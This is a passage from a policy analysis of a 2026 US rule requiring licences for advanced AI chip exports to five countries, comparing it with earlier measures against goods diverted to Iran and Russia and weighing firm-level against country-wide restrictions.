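The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have chosen the countries itself. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The export-control specialists who follow individual smuggling cases work at BIS, so it matters how much influence they had over the list. But the Treasury and the council have access to intelligence and experience with sanctions, and the unusual authorship does not mean the list is wrong.

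The timing also suggests political pressure. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Commerce Department was "scrambling" to show it was taking action, after press reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The administration issued the rule as President Trump left for China, and it took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping. Reuters notes that Trump often makes threats or takes action over technology before such meetings.

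BIS did not ask for comments first, but this is less significant because it has become the normal procedure for AI chips. BIS also issued its chip controls of 2022 and 2023 and the Diffusion Rule as interim final rules, and the law exempts most export controls from the usual consultation. Johnson does quote the American Action Forum, a Washington research group, as saying that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies.

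The list is therefore weak evidence of where chips have been diverted, though this does not show that the risk in the five countries is small. BIS has not published a comparison of countries, so an argument that Thailand is more dangerous than India, for example, would have to rely on the court cases and press investigations.

### The warning to countries that "tolerate evasion"

BIS says that the Commerce Department will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists several consequences that the department will consider:

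- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

The test here is whether a government tolerates evasion, while the test for the five countries is the risk of diversion. That risk depends on what might happen to chips in a country, whatever its government does. A government can prosecute smugglers and welcome American inspectors, as Singapore has, and the country can still have a high-risk port and a large data-centre industry. A government tolerates evasion only if it knows about it, or at least has good reason to know, and fails to act. BIS has not accused any of the five governments of this.

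Some of the threatened consequences are also much heavier. A licence requirement for AI chips affects data centres and their suppliers. Import restrictions could hurt a country's farmers or furniture makers. They would also need legal authority outside the export regulations. Lowering a country's status could make it harder for the country to buy many other controlled goods, such as machine tools or electronics, because BIS uses its country groups to decide which licence exceptions are available.

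The five countries already face one of the penalties for tolerating evasion, a new licence requirement for advanced chips, so the warning gives them a weaker incentive to prevent it. A government that has worked with American investigators is under the same restriction that BIS threatens to impose on one that ignores smuggling, and BIS can now threaten it only with the harsher measures. BIS explains in its summary how the Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list, but not what a country would have to do to be removed.

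The incentive is stronger for countries that are not on the list, such as India or the Philippines. Their governments have a reason to cooperate because the United States has shown with the five listed countries that it will use country-wide licensing. But they can't be sure that cooperation will be enough, since BIS can still add a country because of risk alone. BIS also has not said whether a country that lacks the staff to inspect its data centres would count as tolerating evasion, or whether its government could satisfy Washington by acting against each provider that American officials identify.

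## How third countries were treated over goods diverted to Iran and Russia

Long before they controlled AI chips, governments had to choose between restricting a company and restricting its whole country. In the 2000s, traders in Dubai sent American electronics to Iran. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, companies in Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Hong Kong and Central Asia passed Western goods on to Russia. The United States twice prepared a country-wide measure for places that let goods through to Iran, and is not known to have applied either. The European Union (EU) wrote a similar measure in 2023 and first used it in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan.

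### Dubai and the trade with Iran

#### The Mayrow order

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that Mayrow General Trading, a company in Dubai, and its associates had acquired electronic parts that could be used in homemade bombs like those insurgents were using against American and allied troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. BIS's *General Order Concerning Mayrow General Trading and Related Entities* (2006) required a licence to supply Mayrow with any item covered by US export regulations, and allowed no licence exceptions. The same rules applied to five other companies and two people, all in Dubai.

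Three months later, *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) added nine more parties to the list, and BIS added others in June 2007. In September 2008, BIS moved everyone under the order to the Entity List, along with further parties it suspected of the same conduct, and withdrew the order (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). The new names may mean that the network was setting up new companies, or only that investigators were finding companies that already existed.

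Federal prosecutors in Florida charged Mayrow and others that same month. Two of the accused companies were in Malaysia, so a restriction on the UAE alone would not have covered the whole network. The indictment mentioned about 12,000 microcontrollers, small chips of a kind troops had found in bombs in Iraq. No good public count exists of the parts that passed through Dubai before and after the 2006 order, so it is impossible to say how far the order reduced the trade.

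The case influenced how the United States acts against individual companies. In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2007) proposed widening the Entity List to cover parties that act against US national security or foreign policy. BIS argued that it could then restrict those parties without new licence requirements for "entire destinations or items", and with little burden on others. BIS adopted the change in 2008 and used it to list Megaspeed in 2026.

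#### Country Group C and the UAE export control law

Four months before that proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) had asked for comments on restricting entire destinations. Exporters would need additional licences for countries in a new category called "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Many observers took the UAE to be the main target.

BIS listed several factors it would consider before putting a country in the group. Export Law Blog first mentions the volume of goods passing through the country. According to FreightWaves, the others included weak export controls, an inability to stop diversion, and a government that would not or could not help the United States intercept shipments. Exporters to a listed country could expect to file more applications and get fewer approvals, and their customers could expect more inspections.

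The volume of transit trade is an odd reason to suspect a country, because a busy port handles a lot of it even if its traders are honest. The other factors concern what the government does, so a country might avoid the list by passing and enforcing a law.

The UAE issued a federal export control law in August 2007, six months after the proposal. The law let the authorities ban, restrict or require permits for exports and reexports of sensitive goods. BIS never finished the Country Group C rule, and its regulations still leave that group blank.

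The sequence suggests that BIS got the UAE to legislate by threatening a country-wide restriction, without having to impose it. But the UAE also had other reasons to legislate. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution already required every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and in December 2006 the Council had banned supplies for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Nobody has published evidence that separates the influence of these UN measures from that of the BIS proposal.

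Diversion through the UAE continued after the law passed. In October 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still adding companies in Türkiye and the UAE to the Entity List. One was TGB Aviation, a Turkish firm that the bureau linked to shipments of American aircraft parts to Iran.

The UAE's standing as a country has nevertheless improved. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, whose members qualify for more licence exceptions. The October 2023 chip rule had covered the UAE through its membership of D:4. The upgrade followed years of negotiation over AI and investment, so it is better evidence of relations between the two governments than of how many goods are still diverted to Iran.

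#### The 2010 law on diversion to Iran

Congress took up the idea that BIS had abandoned and turned it into a legal duty. Title III of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) reuses the phrase "Destination of Diversion Concern".

Under the U.S. Code's *Destinations of Diversion Concern*, the president must designate a country after determining that its government "allows substantial diversion" of certain goods, services or technologies to Iran, including items the UN has banned for Iran. The Director of National Intelligence provides background in a report that must be updated at least once a year.

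The president then sends Congress a list of what is being diverted through the country, and has 45 days after that to require licences under the U.S. Code. The president can delay the licence requirement for 12 months if the country's government is taking steps to build an export control system and the United States is helping or encouraging it. A designation ends when the president certifies that the country has strengthened its controls enough to prevent the diversion.

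No president is publicly known to have designated a country. The reports to Congress may be classified, so a designation could in theory have stayed secret while the president delayed the licence requirement, but exporters would have had to know about the requirement once it took effect. The country-wide part of the law has therefore almost certainly gone unused.

Diversion to Iran continued after 2010, as the 2025 listings show, so there were cases to act on. But the law made designation easy to avoid, because the president has to designate a country only after making the determination. Making it would have meant publicly accusing a government of allowing the trade, and the obvious candidate was the UAE, which hosts American forces. Some governments may also have tightened their controls to avoid being designated, but no trade figures exist that would show such an effect.

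### US listings over goods for Russia

When goods were diverted to Russia, the United States again relied mainly on listing companies. From 2022, BIS added parties in third countries to the Entity List for supplying Russia, and in August 2024 it added more than a hundred parties at once, in Russia, China, Türkiye, the UAE and elsewhere. The Treasury froze the assets of many others.

Belarus was an exception. In March 2022 BIS extended its main controls on Russia to the whole of Belarus, partly to stop Russia from getting banned goods through it. But the United States was also punishing Belarus for taking part in the war by letting Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. The United States imposed no comparable restriction on Türkiye, the UAE or Hong Kong over goods diverted to Russia.

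In June 2024, BIS listed eight addresses in Hong Kong, a measure broader than listing a single company but narrower than restricting the whole territory. The following month, a US official told Reuters that shipments of high-priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong had fallen by more than a quarter in the first five months of 2024. The address listings came too late to have caused that fall, but earlier listings may have contributed to it.

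Türkiye's figures are also hard to attribute to any one measure. The Financial Times found that in the first nine months of 2023 Türkiye exported $158 million of sensitive goods to Russia and five neighbouring countries suspected of passing them on. That was about three times as much as in the same months of 2022, even though the United States was already listing Turkish companies. The trade fell sharply in early 2024, after President Biden signed an order in December 2023 threatening sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many Turkish banks became reluctant to process any Russian payments, so the threat to banks explains the drop better than the listing of individual traders does.

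This matters for the comparison with cloud providers because a bank with customers in New York and Frankfurt has much more to lose from being listed than a small trading company, which can close down and start again under a new name. Some evidence for this comes from the EU, which in April 2026 removed five financial institutions from one of its lists because they had closed loopholes and ended the activities that had put them there.

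### The EU's last-resort rule

#### Engagement, then firms, then the country

The EU has set out in writing the order in which it should use its measures. *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1214 of 23 June 2023* (2023), which member governments adopted in their eleventh package of sanctions on Russia, added the rule that became Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014.

The EU begins by working with the third country's government, through diplomacy and technical help. If goods keep reaching Russia, it acts against the companies responsible. It can freeze a company's assets, or put it on a list of parties to which European exporters may sell sensitive goods only in narrow circumstances. It then approaches the government again. The Council may restrict exports to the country itself only if the volume, type or systematic nature of the evasion makes it "manifest" that these steps are not enough.

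Even then, the restriction covers only goods that the EU already bans for Russia and that are sensitive or useful to Russia's military. The country must also present a "continuing and particularly high risk" of being used for evasion. Euronews (2023) reported that officials had in mind widespread, long-lasting evasion involving a variety of companies. In its view, using the tool would in practice label the country an accomplice, or at least a government that ignored the evasion.

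The EU's order of steps closely matches the usual argument for acting against a single provider first. It also requires the EU to keep talking to the host government after punishing the firms, a condition the argument often leaves out.

#### Kyrgyzstan in April 2026

The Council first used the rule almost three years later, on 23 April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of two types of goods, which it identified by customs code:

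- machining centres for metal (code 8457 10), which cut precise parts and are common in arms factories
- equipment that transmits voice or data, including routers (code 8517 62), which armies use for field networks and for controlling drones.

The Council based its decision on trade in "common high-priority items", a list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of these goods from the EU were nearly nine times their pre-war level, and its exports of them to Russia were thirteen times their pre-war level.

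These figures are strong evidence that Kyrgyzstan had become a route to Russia, because its own economy had not grown nearly enough to need nine times as many of these goods. But the Council gave percentages without amounts, so the increases may have started from very small amounts. The figures also cover the whole list of high-priority goods rather than only the two types in the ban. Kyrgyz exports to Russia may also include goods from China or elsewhere, which a ban on European exports cannot stop.

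The Council also found that Kyrgyzstan's government had neither adopted nor enforced adequate measures, although the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, and other officials had raised the problem repeatedly. Kyrgyzstan disputes this. According to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026), its foreign ministry complained that the EU had acted despite continuing negotiations and prompt Kyrgyz replies to its requests.

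The complaint about double standards has some merit, since Kyrgyzstan was not the only suspected route. Kharon reports that Kazakhstan's imports from the EU rose by nearly 70 per cent while its recorded exports to Russia rose by only 14 per cent. Analysts suspect that some of the missing goods went to Russia unrecorded, although Kazakhstan may have been buying more for itself. Thompson (2026), in *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*, describes Kyrgyzstan as a test case, and the EU loses little by testing sanctions on a small economy.

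The Council's ban is narrow, covering two categories of goods. Bland (2026), in *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*, cites local reports that the EU was watching about 80 categories, around 50 of which had turned up in Russian weapons. In 2025 the EU exported about $2.43 billion of goods to Kyrgyzstan, according to Trading Economics' *European Union Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Kyrgyzstan* (2026). The customs heading that includes the banned telecoms equipment accounted for $11.8 million of this, about 0.5 per cent. O'Sullivan had said in February that the goods of concern were a small part of the trade and had little economic importance for Kyrgyzstan.

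The EU also needed far more agreement for its sanctions than the US Secretary of Commerce needs to add a country to the chip rule. All 27 member governments must approve EU sanctions, and vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia had held up the package since February, as Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* (2026) reports.

#### What has happened since the ban

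Kyrgyzstan began closing companies within weeks. In May 2026 it ordered 50 businesses to stop operating because they posed sanctions risks, and in August it moved to liquidate another 19. By 20 October, 52 companies had shut, 57 were in compulsory liquidation and state banks had closed more than 240 accounts, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Sanctions Compliance*.

Judging by the Council's own account, this is more than the EU had obtained in three years of talks. But the ban was only part of the pressure. The same package cut off Kyrgyz banks from transactions with Europe, and Britain and the United States were also pressing the government. Kyrgyzstan did not name the companies or say what they traded in when it announced the first closures, so it is impossible to tell whether they had been shipping machine tools or whether their owners have since opened new companies.

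The EU kept listing companies after it had restricted the country. In its April package, it had added 60 parties to its export-control list, including some in Türkiye, the UAE, Hong Kong and Thailand, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In July it added 51 more. Ismailov (2026), in *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, reports that these included three companies in Kyrgyzstan and two in Kazakhstan. The United States had already sanctioned one of the Kazakh companies in June 2024, and Britain had sanctioned the other that November, so the EU acted up to two years after its allies.

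It is too early to judge the ban by trade figures. Direct European exports of the two goods to Kyrgyzstan should fall to almost nothing because they are now illegal, but that would show only that European exporters were obeying the law. The ban would have reduced Russia's supply only if Russia received fewer of these goods in total, counting shipments through Kazakhstan and other neighbours.

### What each government had to find

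The older measures all asked what the host government was doing. BIS dropped that question when it chose the five countries in November 2026.

| Measure | Test for restricting a country | Way out | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country Group C (proposed 2007) | Several factors, including weak controls and lack of cooperation | BIS never settled this | No |
| CISADA, Title III (2010) | The government allows substantial diversion to Iran | The president certifies that controls are adequate | No known case |
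| EU Article 12f (2023) | Systematic evasion that the authorities fail to prevent, after other steps | The Council removes the country | Kyrgyzstan, for two types of goods |
| US five-country rule (2026) | A higher-than-normal risk of diversion | Not stated | Five countries, for advanced AI chips |

Singapore would probably not have met the EU's test for restriction, given its fraud prosecution and its joint visit to Megaspeed with American agents. Indonesia and Brazil would have been even harder to restrict, because there was no public record of failed measures against their companies. The tests that required a finding against a government led to only one country-wide restriction in nineteen years. A government that wants to act quickly, or to avoid insulting a friendly country, has good reason to prefer a test based on risk.

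The EU also went further than BIS, imposing a ban rather than a licence requirement. A Malaysian hospital can apply for a licence to buy Nvidia chips, but a Kyrgyz factory generally cannot buy a European machining centre.

### How AI chips differ

The Iranian and Russian cases involved ordinary industrial goods. AI chips differ from those goods in three ways that affect whether restrictions should target a company or a whole country.

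#### Suppliers

Many companies make microcontrollers, routers and machine tools and sell them through thousands of distributors. If European machining centres stop reaching Russia, its factories can look for Chinese ones. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, so the United States can enforce much of a chip restriction through a few sellers. A country-wide restriction on chips should also be harder to get around than the EU's ban, because a buyer in Malaysia cannot easily find an equally good chip outside American control.

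#### Value

A microcontroller of the kind in the Mayrow case costs a few dollars, and no manufacturer could afford to investigate everyone who buys one. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers costs more than $3 million, so the seller can reasonably check who owns the customer, visit the site and ask later whether the rack is still there. Officials can also review licence applications one by one without being overwhelmed by small orders. But the high price also helps smugglers, who can make a large profit from a single shipment and afford better false papers.

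#### Use without possession

The EU built its case against Kyrgyzstan on trade statistics. A Russian factory cannot use a machining centre in Bishkek until someone ships it to Russia, and that shipment may appear in the statistics. The same kind of evidence would help with diverted servers but not with rented chips. A chip in Johor can be rented without leaving the building, so the rental would not appear in Malaysia's export figures.

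Cryptocurrency exchanges are more like cloud rental than diverted goods are, because customers can use them from another country without receiving any goods. In February 2025 the EU sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange, and its business moved to other Russian companies. The Council concluded that sanctioning more exchanges would probably lead people to set up new ones, and in April 2026 it banned dealings with every crypto provider in Russia. By July, Russian users had turned to platforms abroad. In response, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2026) created a power to ban dealings with all crypto platforms in any third country the EU names.

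With exchanges, the EU gave up on listing single companies much sooner than it had with machine tools, because the business moved faster than the EU could update its lists. American officials worry about the same problem. An exchange is mostly software, so its owners can reopen it under another name in a few weeks, but a cloud provider that wants to replace a listed rival needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity. It has to get the chips from sellers whom the United States can reach, unless it can buy or take over the listed provider's chips.

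## Why one provider is the usual target, and what several violations change

Many officials and companies prefer to act against the firm first and restrict its country only if that fails. The EU's rule for Russia puts this preference into law. The argument for this order has four premises, and each has supporters, though hardly anyone sets out all four together.

1. The firm is at fault, and its country is not. Singapore's government takes this line. After the five-country rule came out, it said it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.
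2. Action against the firm stops most of the flow. The US Department of Justice and the Commerce Department imply this when they call their record of charging chip smugglers "extremely strong". The analyst Chris McGuire disagrees, and says that listing Megaspeed had "ZERO effect", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).
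3. A country-wide restriction costs lawful buyers and friendly governments more. The American chip industry made this case against the AI Diffusion Rule, whose licensing requirements it called "onerous" in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).
4. The wider measure remains available later. The EU relies on this when it treats restrictions on a country as a last resort.

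The claim about fault concerns fairness, while the others mostly concern results. A government could therefore decide that the host country shares the blame and still act against the provider first, because that has fewer drawbacks. It could also restrict a host country it considers blameless.

### How far the host government is to blame

A provider can break US export law through no fault of its host government, or with that government's help. Most cases fall between these extremes.

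| What the host government did | Evidence that would show it | What it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | State bodies ordered, paid for or received the chips, or officials issued false papers | A country-wide restriction, because nobody can rely on its assurances |
| Knew and tolerated it | It had specific warnings and the power to act, and did nothing | A deadline, then a country-wide restriction |
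| Lacked law or staff | It had no offence to charge, no records of buyers or too few inspectors, but acted when it could | Information and help, with closer checks on large shipments in the meantime |
| Was deceived | The provider lied to local customs officers or police | A joint investigation, and action against the provider alone |

The response depends on what the government could have done differently. Pressure may persuade a government that ignores smuggling to act, but it does little when the government has only a few inspectors and no list of data centres.

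It can be hard for Washington to tell whether a government tolerates chip diversion or is unable to stop it, because the chips leave either way. A good test is to give the host government the name and address of a suspect company and see whether it acts. Indonesia has passed a test of this kind. Ang reports that the FBI asked for help tracing chips that Megaspeed had bought, and that Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary in 2026. They found unused server racks without the AI chips. The raid did not show where the chips were, but a government that wanted to protect the trade would probably not have carried it out.

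Singapore's government appears mainly to have been deceived by companies. Its police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). That was three months before the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records. The police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

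However, some of Singapore's difficulty comes from its own choice, because its police act only on local offences such as fraud. Singapore, in turn, complains that it received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during the investigation.

Malaysia is the hardest case. It requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because Malaysian officials lacked proper records and were struggling to enforce the new rules (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Nvidia may have some of the missing information, since it requires its cloud partners to share some details about their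 customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

A government that could collect the records but has not done so may prefer not to know what they show, even if its failure looks like incapacity. Malaysia had a motive to avoid closer checks. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that business was probably lawful, but closer checks could have put it at risk.

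Malaysia's response in November was mixed. On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". By then, the press had been reporting on Megaspeed's missing chips for about a year. Three days later, with new US controls expected soon, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, and denied that it had cleared the company. After BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with all seven (Goh 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*).

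Malaysia's government moved too fast to have been protecting smugglers, though it might have acted a year earlier if it had been keen to find out about them. Malaysia maintains that Washington made no formal request. If so, Malaysia had not yet faced the test that Indonesia passed.

There is less evidence about the other two countries. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Inspections would be better evidence than that promise. Brazil has no known violation, so there is no fault to assign there.

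Based on the public record, none of the five governments took part in diversion. There is some reason to suspect that Malaysia's government tolerated it, but weak rules explain the evidence at least as well.

### What the number of offenders shows

It is easy to blame the company when one provider breaks the rules, but people start to blame the country when several do. The country may be at fault, but the number of violators is weaker evidence of that than it seems, as a hypothetical example shows.

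Suppose a country has 40 providers. If its government enforces the rules carefully, each provider has a 2 per cent chance of offending. If enforcement is lax, the chance is 10 per cent. Investigators check all 40 and find three offenders that have nothing to do with one another. The probability of exactly three is:

9,880 × p³ × (1 − p)³⁷

Here p is each provider's chance of offending, and 9,880 is the number of ways to pick three providers out of 40. The chance of exactly three offenders is 20 per cent if enforcement is lax and 3.7 per cent if it is careful. Finding three offenders is therefore evidence of lax enforcement, with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1.

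Each offender multiplies the odds that enforcement is lax rather than careful by five, because a provider has a 10 per cent chance of offending under lax enforcement and a 2 per cent chance under careful enforcement. Each honest provider lowers those odds by about 8 per cent, because honest providers are slightly more common under careful enforcement. Three offenders therefore multiply the odds by 125, and the 37 honest providers reduce that to about 5. Roughly 19 honest providers cancel out one offender, so counting only the offenders is misleading.

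Odds of 5 to 1 are also less decisive than they sound. An official who had been 80 per cent confident that enforcement was careful should now think there is a 57 per cent chance that it is lax. That could justify asking the host government hard questions, but it is a weak basis for restricting every buyer in the country.

#### Offenders with the same owner

Now suppose that one person owns all three offenders. A single decision to break the law could explain all three companies' violations, so they should count as one offender. One offender among 40 providers favours "careful" by about 5 to 1, which reverses the conclusion even though the investigators have found the same three companies doing the same things.

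In a real example, BIS listed seven companies in three countries in November 2026, but as evidence about enforcement they are closer to one offender, or perhaps two. Liang identifies six of them as Megaspeed, its parent and four of its subsidiaries. The seventh is Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which had a financial arrangement with one of those four subsidiaries. Even calling the companies offenders goes further than BIS did, since it listed them for the risk they posed.

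A shared supplier can have a similar effect. If three Malaysian providers bought their servers through the same dishonest sales manager in California, the first enforcement failure to look into would be in California.

#### The size of the market

In a larger market of 200 providers, the same three offenders would point to careful enforcement. Careful enforcement would produce four offenders on average and lax enforcement 20, so the odds favour careful enforcement by more than 150,000 to 1. The exact figure is unreliable because it assumes that investigators found every offender and that the two rates are exactly right. But it shows that the number of offenders can be very misleading without the total number of providers.

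Malaysia had 117 approved data-centre projects in November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If each were a separate provider, two or three offenders would be normal under careful enforcement. The number of providers is probably lower, since one company can have several projects. Nobody knows how often providers offend.

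#### Where investigators look

Investigators rarely check a whole market. If they choose 20 of the 200 providers at random and find three offenders, the finding now favours "lax" by about 29 to 1, because 15 per cent of a random sample broke the rules. But if they chose the 20 using tip-offs good enough to lead them to nearly every offender in the country, three is close to the national total, which again favours "careful". To interpret the result, an official has to know how the investigators decided whom to check.

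In Southeast Asia, many of the investigators were looking into Megaspeed. American agents visited its premises in Singapore, an FBI request led to the raid in Indonesia, and Malaysian officials talked about visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. Political attention also focused on Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November.

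Investigators who trace a company with subsidiaries in four countries are likely to find something suspicious in all four. That does not show that enforcement is worse there than in India or Vietnam, unless they have looked as hard in those two. Even good evidence of lax enforcement would not show whether the government was tolerating the trade or had too few inspectors.

### The value and cost of waiting

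If the United States acts against a provider first, it can still legally restrict the country afterwards, because BIS can require licences for a country at any time without finding anyone at fault. By waiting, officials may learn that action against the provider was enough, in which case lawful buyers never have to apply for licences. If officials instead restrict the whole country at once, they can lift the restriction if it proves unnecessary, but by then investors may have taken their data centres elsewhere. The drawback of waiting is that chips that reach China in the meantime cannot be recovered.

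A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off. Say it takes a year to find out whether action against a provider has worked, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it has failed. Failure would mean that 2,000 chips a month keep reaching China that country-wide licensing would have stopped. The expected loss from waiting is 0.25 × 12 × 2,000, or 6,000 chips, but waiting also has a 75 per cent chance of sparing everyone else the restriction. If officials could judge the result in three months, the expected loss would fall to 1,500 chips. If the chance of failure were 75 per cent, the expected loss over a year would be 18,000 chips.

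The chance of failure depends largely on whether the trade moves to another firm. The government decides how long to wait, and in the Megaspeed case it waited a long time. Liang cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The company was still small in 2023, so it must have bought most of the hardware in or after 2024, the year the Commerce Department opened its investigation. Nobody has shown that this hardware went to China, so the $4.6 billion does not measure the harm caused by the delay.

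This delay is better evidence that the US government acted slowly against Megaspeed than that acting against single providers is too slow. BIS could have sent "is informed" letters about Megaspeed to Nvidia and the main server makers as soon as it had reasonable cause for concern. The Star's *Singapore and the US agree to keep discussing Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US agencies had pushed to blacklist the company. But the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after a request from the Justice Department, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The pause may have helped the criminal case, and it probably explains some of the delay in listing the company.

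The country-wide measure was no quicker. BIS had a draft for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025 but issued nothing for sixteen months, perhaps because of trade talks. A government can stop its officials from using a measure even when the law allows it.

#### Does the option lose value?

A licence requirement doesn't affect servers that are already running unless the owner transfers them or changes their use. The longer a government waits, the more chips are installed before the requirement can apply to them. Buyers may also stock up before the rule takes effect. Anyone who read about the draft in July 2025 had well over a year to do so. BIS gave much less notice of the final rule, which it filed on 16 November and put into effect three days later.

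On the other hand, chips improve so fast that a late restriction can still block most of the computing power that matters. Nvidia's Rubin has about nine times the TPP of an H100. If 9,000 H100s slipped through while officials waited, stopping about 1,000 Rubins would prevent an equal gain in computing power. It would not undo the work Chinese companies had already done on the older chips.

A threat can also be more useful before a government carries it out. Evidence from the first weeks after the November rule is mixed. Thailand and Malaysia both promised closer checks, so the restriction did not end cooperation. But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies while rejecting limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers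 to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he has since raised the matter with Singapore and argued for a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc. A measure against Megaspeed alone would have given these governments much less reason to negotiate together.

### A licence requirement as a precaution

Supporters of country-wide licensing can accept that the provider is to blame, that its government did nothing wrong and that three offenders prove very little, and still reject the conclusion. They can argue that a licence requirement is a precaution, like a bag search at an airport. Staff search every bag because they cannot tell in advance which one is dangerous, and nobody takes the search as an accusation. BIS likewise wants to see who is buying large numbers of chips before the chips leave.

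The text of the five-country rule fits this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases the licence requirement on an "unacceptable risk of diversion", and separately threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". There is also a precedent from January 2023, when BIS extended its new chip controls on China to Macau. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives two reasons, Macau's status as a part of China and the "potential risk of diversion". Neither is a finding that anyone in Macau had done wrong. But Macau's position made the risk obvious, and Brazil is not in a comparable position.

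If restrictions are based on risk, the number of chips matters more than the number of offenders. Twenty small providers that each diverted 100 chips would have moved 2,000 in total, while Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more than 136,000. A company of that size is good evidence of how many chips could go missing before anyone noticed, though a single case is weak evidence of how well Singapore or Malaysia enforces its laws in general.

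Licensing would also produce information that host governments lack, because exporters have to tell BIS who is buying the chips and what they are for. Malaysia's trade minister asked for something close to this on 1 December. If BIS shared the applications, an honest but poorly informed government could more easily find offenders itself.

This reply succeeds against the argument from fault. A government can take precautions against a country without blaming it, and Singapore's good conduct does not show that its chip trade is safe. But precautions have to meet their own standards. Because people in quarantine have done nothing wrong, health officials must give them evidence of the danger, restrict them no more than the danger requires, and release them once they test negative. BIS has published no comparison of the risk in different countries and has not said how any of the five can get off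 the list.

How BIS handles applications will determine whether the restriction goes further than the risk requires. "Precaution" is a fair description if BIS approves an ordinary order from a Malaysian hospital within a month. But if the hospital waits a year, or gets a refusal that an American-owned competitor would never have faced, the lack of any accusation against Malaysia will make little difference to the hospital.

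## Whether the trade moves to another firm or another country

The case for acting first against a provider assumes that this would end most of the trade it handled. But the chips may reach China through another company, which is known as displacement. A country-wide restriction has a similar weakness, because buyers can move to a country where they don't need a licence. The choice between the two measures depends partly on whether the trade can move more easily to another company or to another country.

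### What it takes to replace an offender

Some offenders are only traders. A shell company that buys servers and sends them to China needs a registered name, a bank account, someone to sign the forms and a warehouse for a few weeks. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists it, its owners can register another company cheaply. Rival smugglers may also be ready to take over its business. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two smuggling cases from March 2026 alone, and lists shell companies, fake compliance audits and Southeast Asian intermediaries among the methods. The two cases were unrelated, so breaking up one network would have left the other in business.

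A new shell company is less useful for very large orders. The Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro indictment allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years. A newly registered company could hardly place orders that large without raising questions, unless someone at the supplier helped, as prosecutors allege happened in that case.

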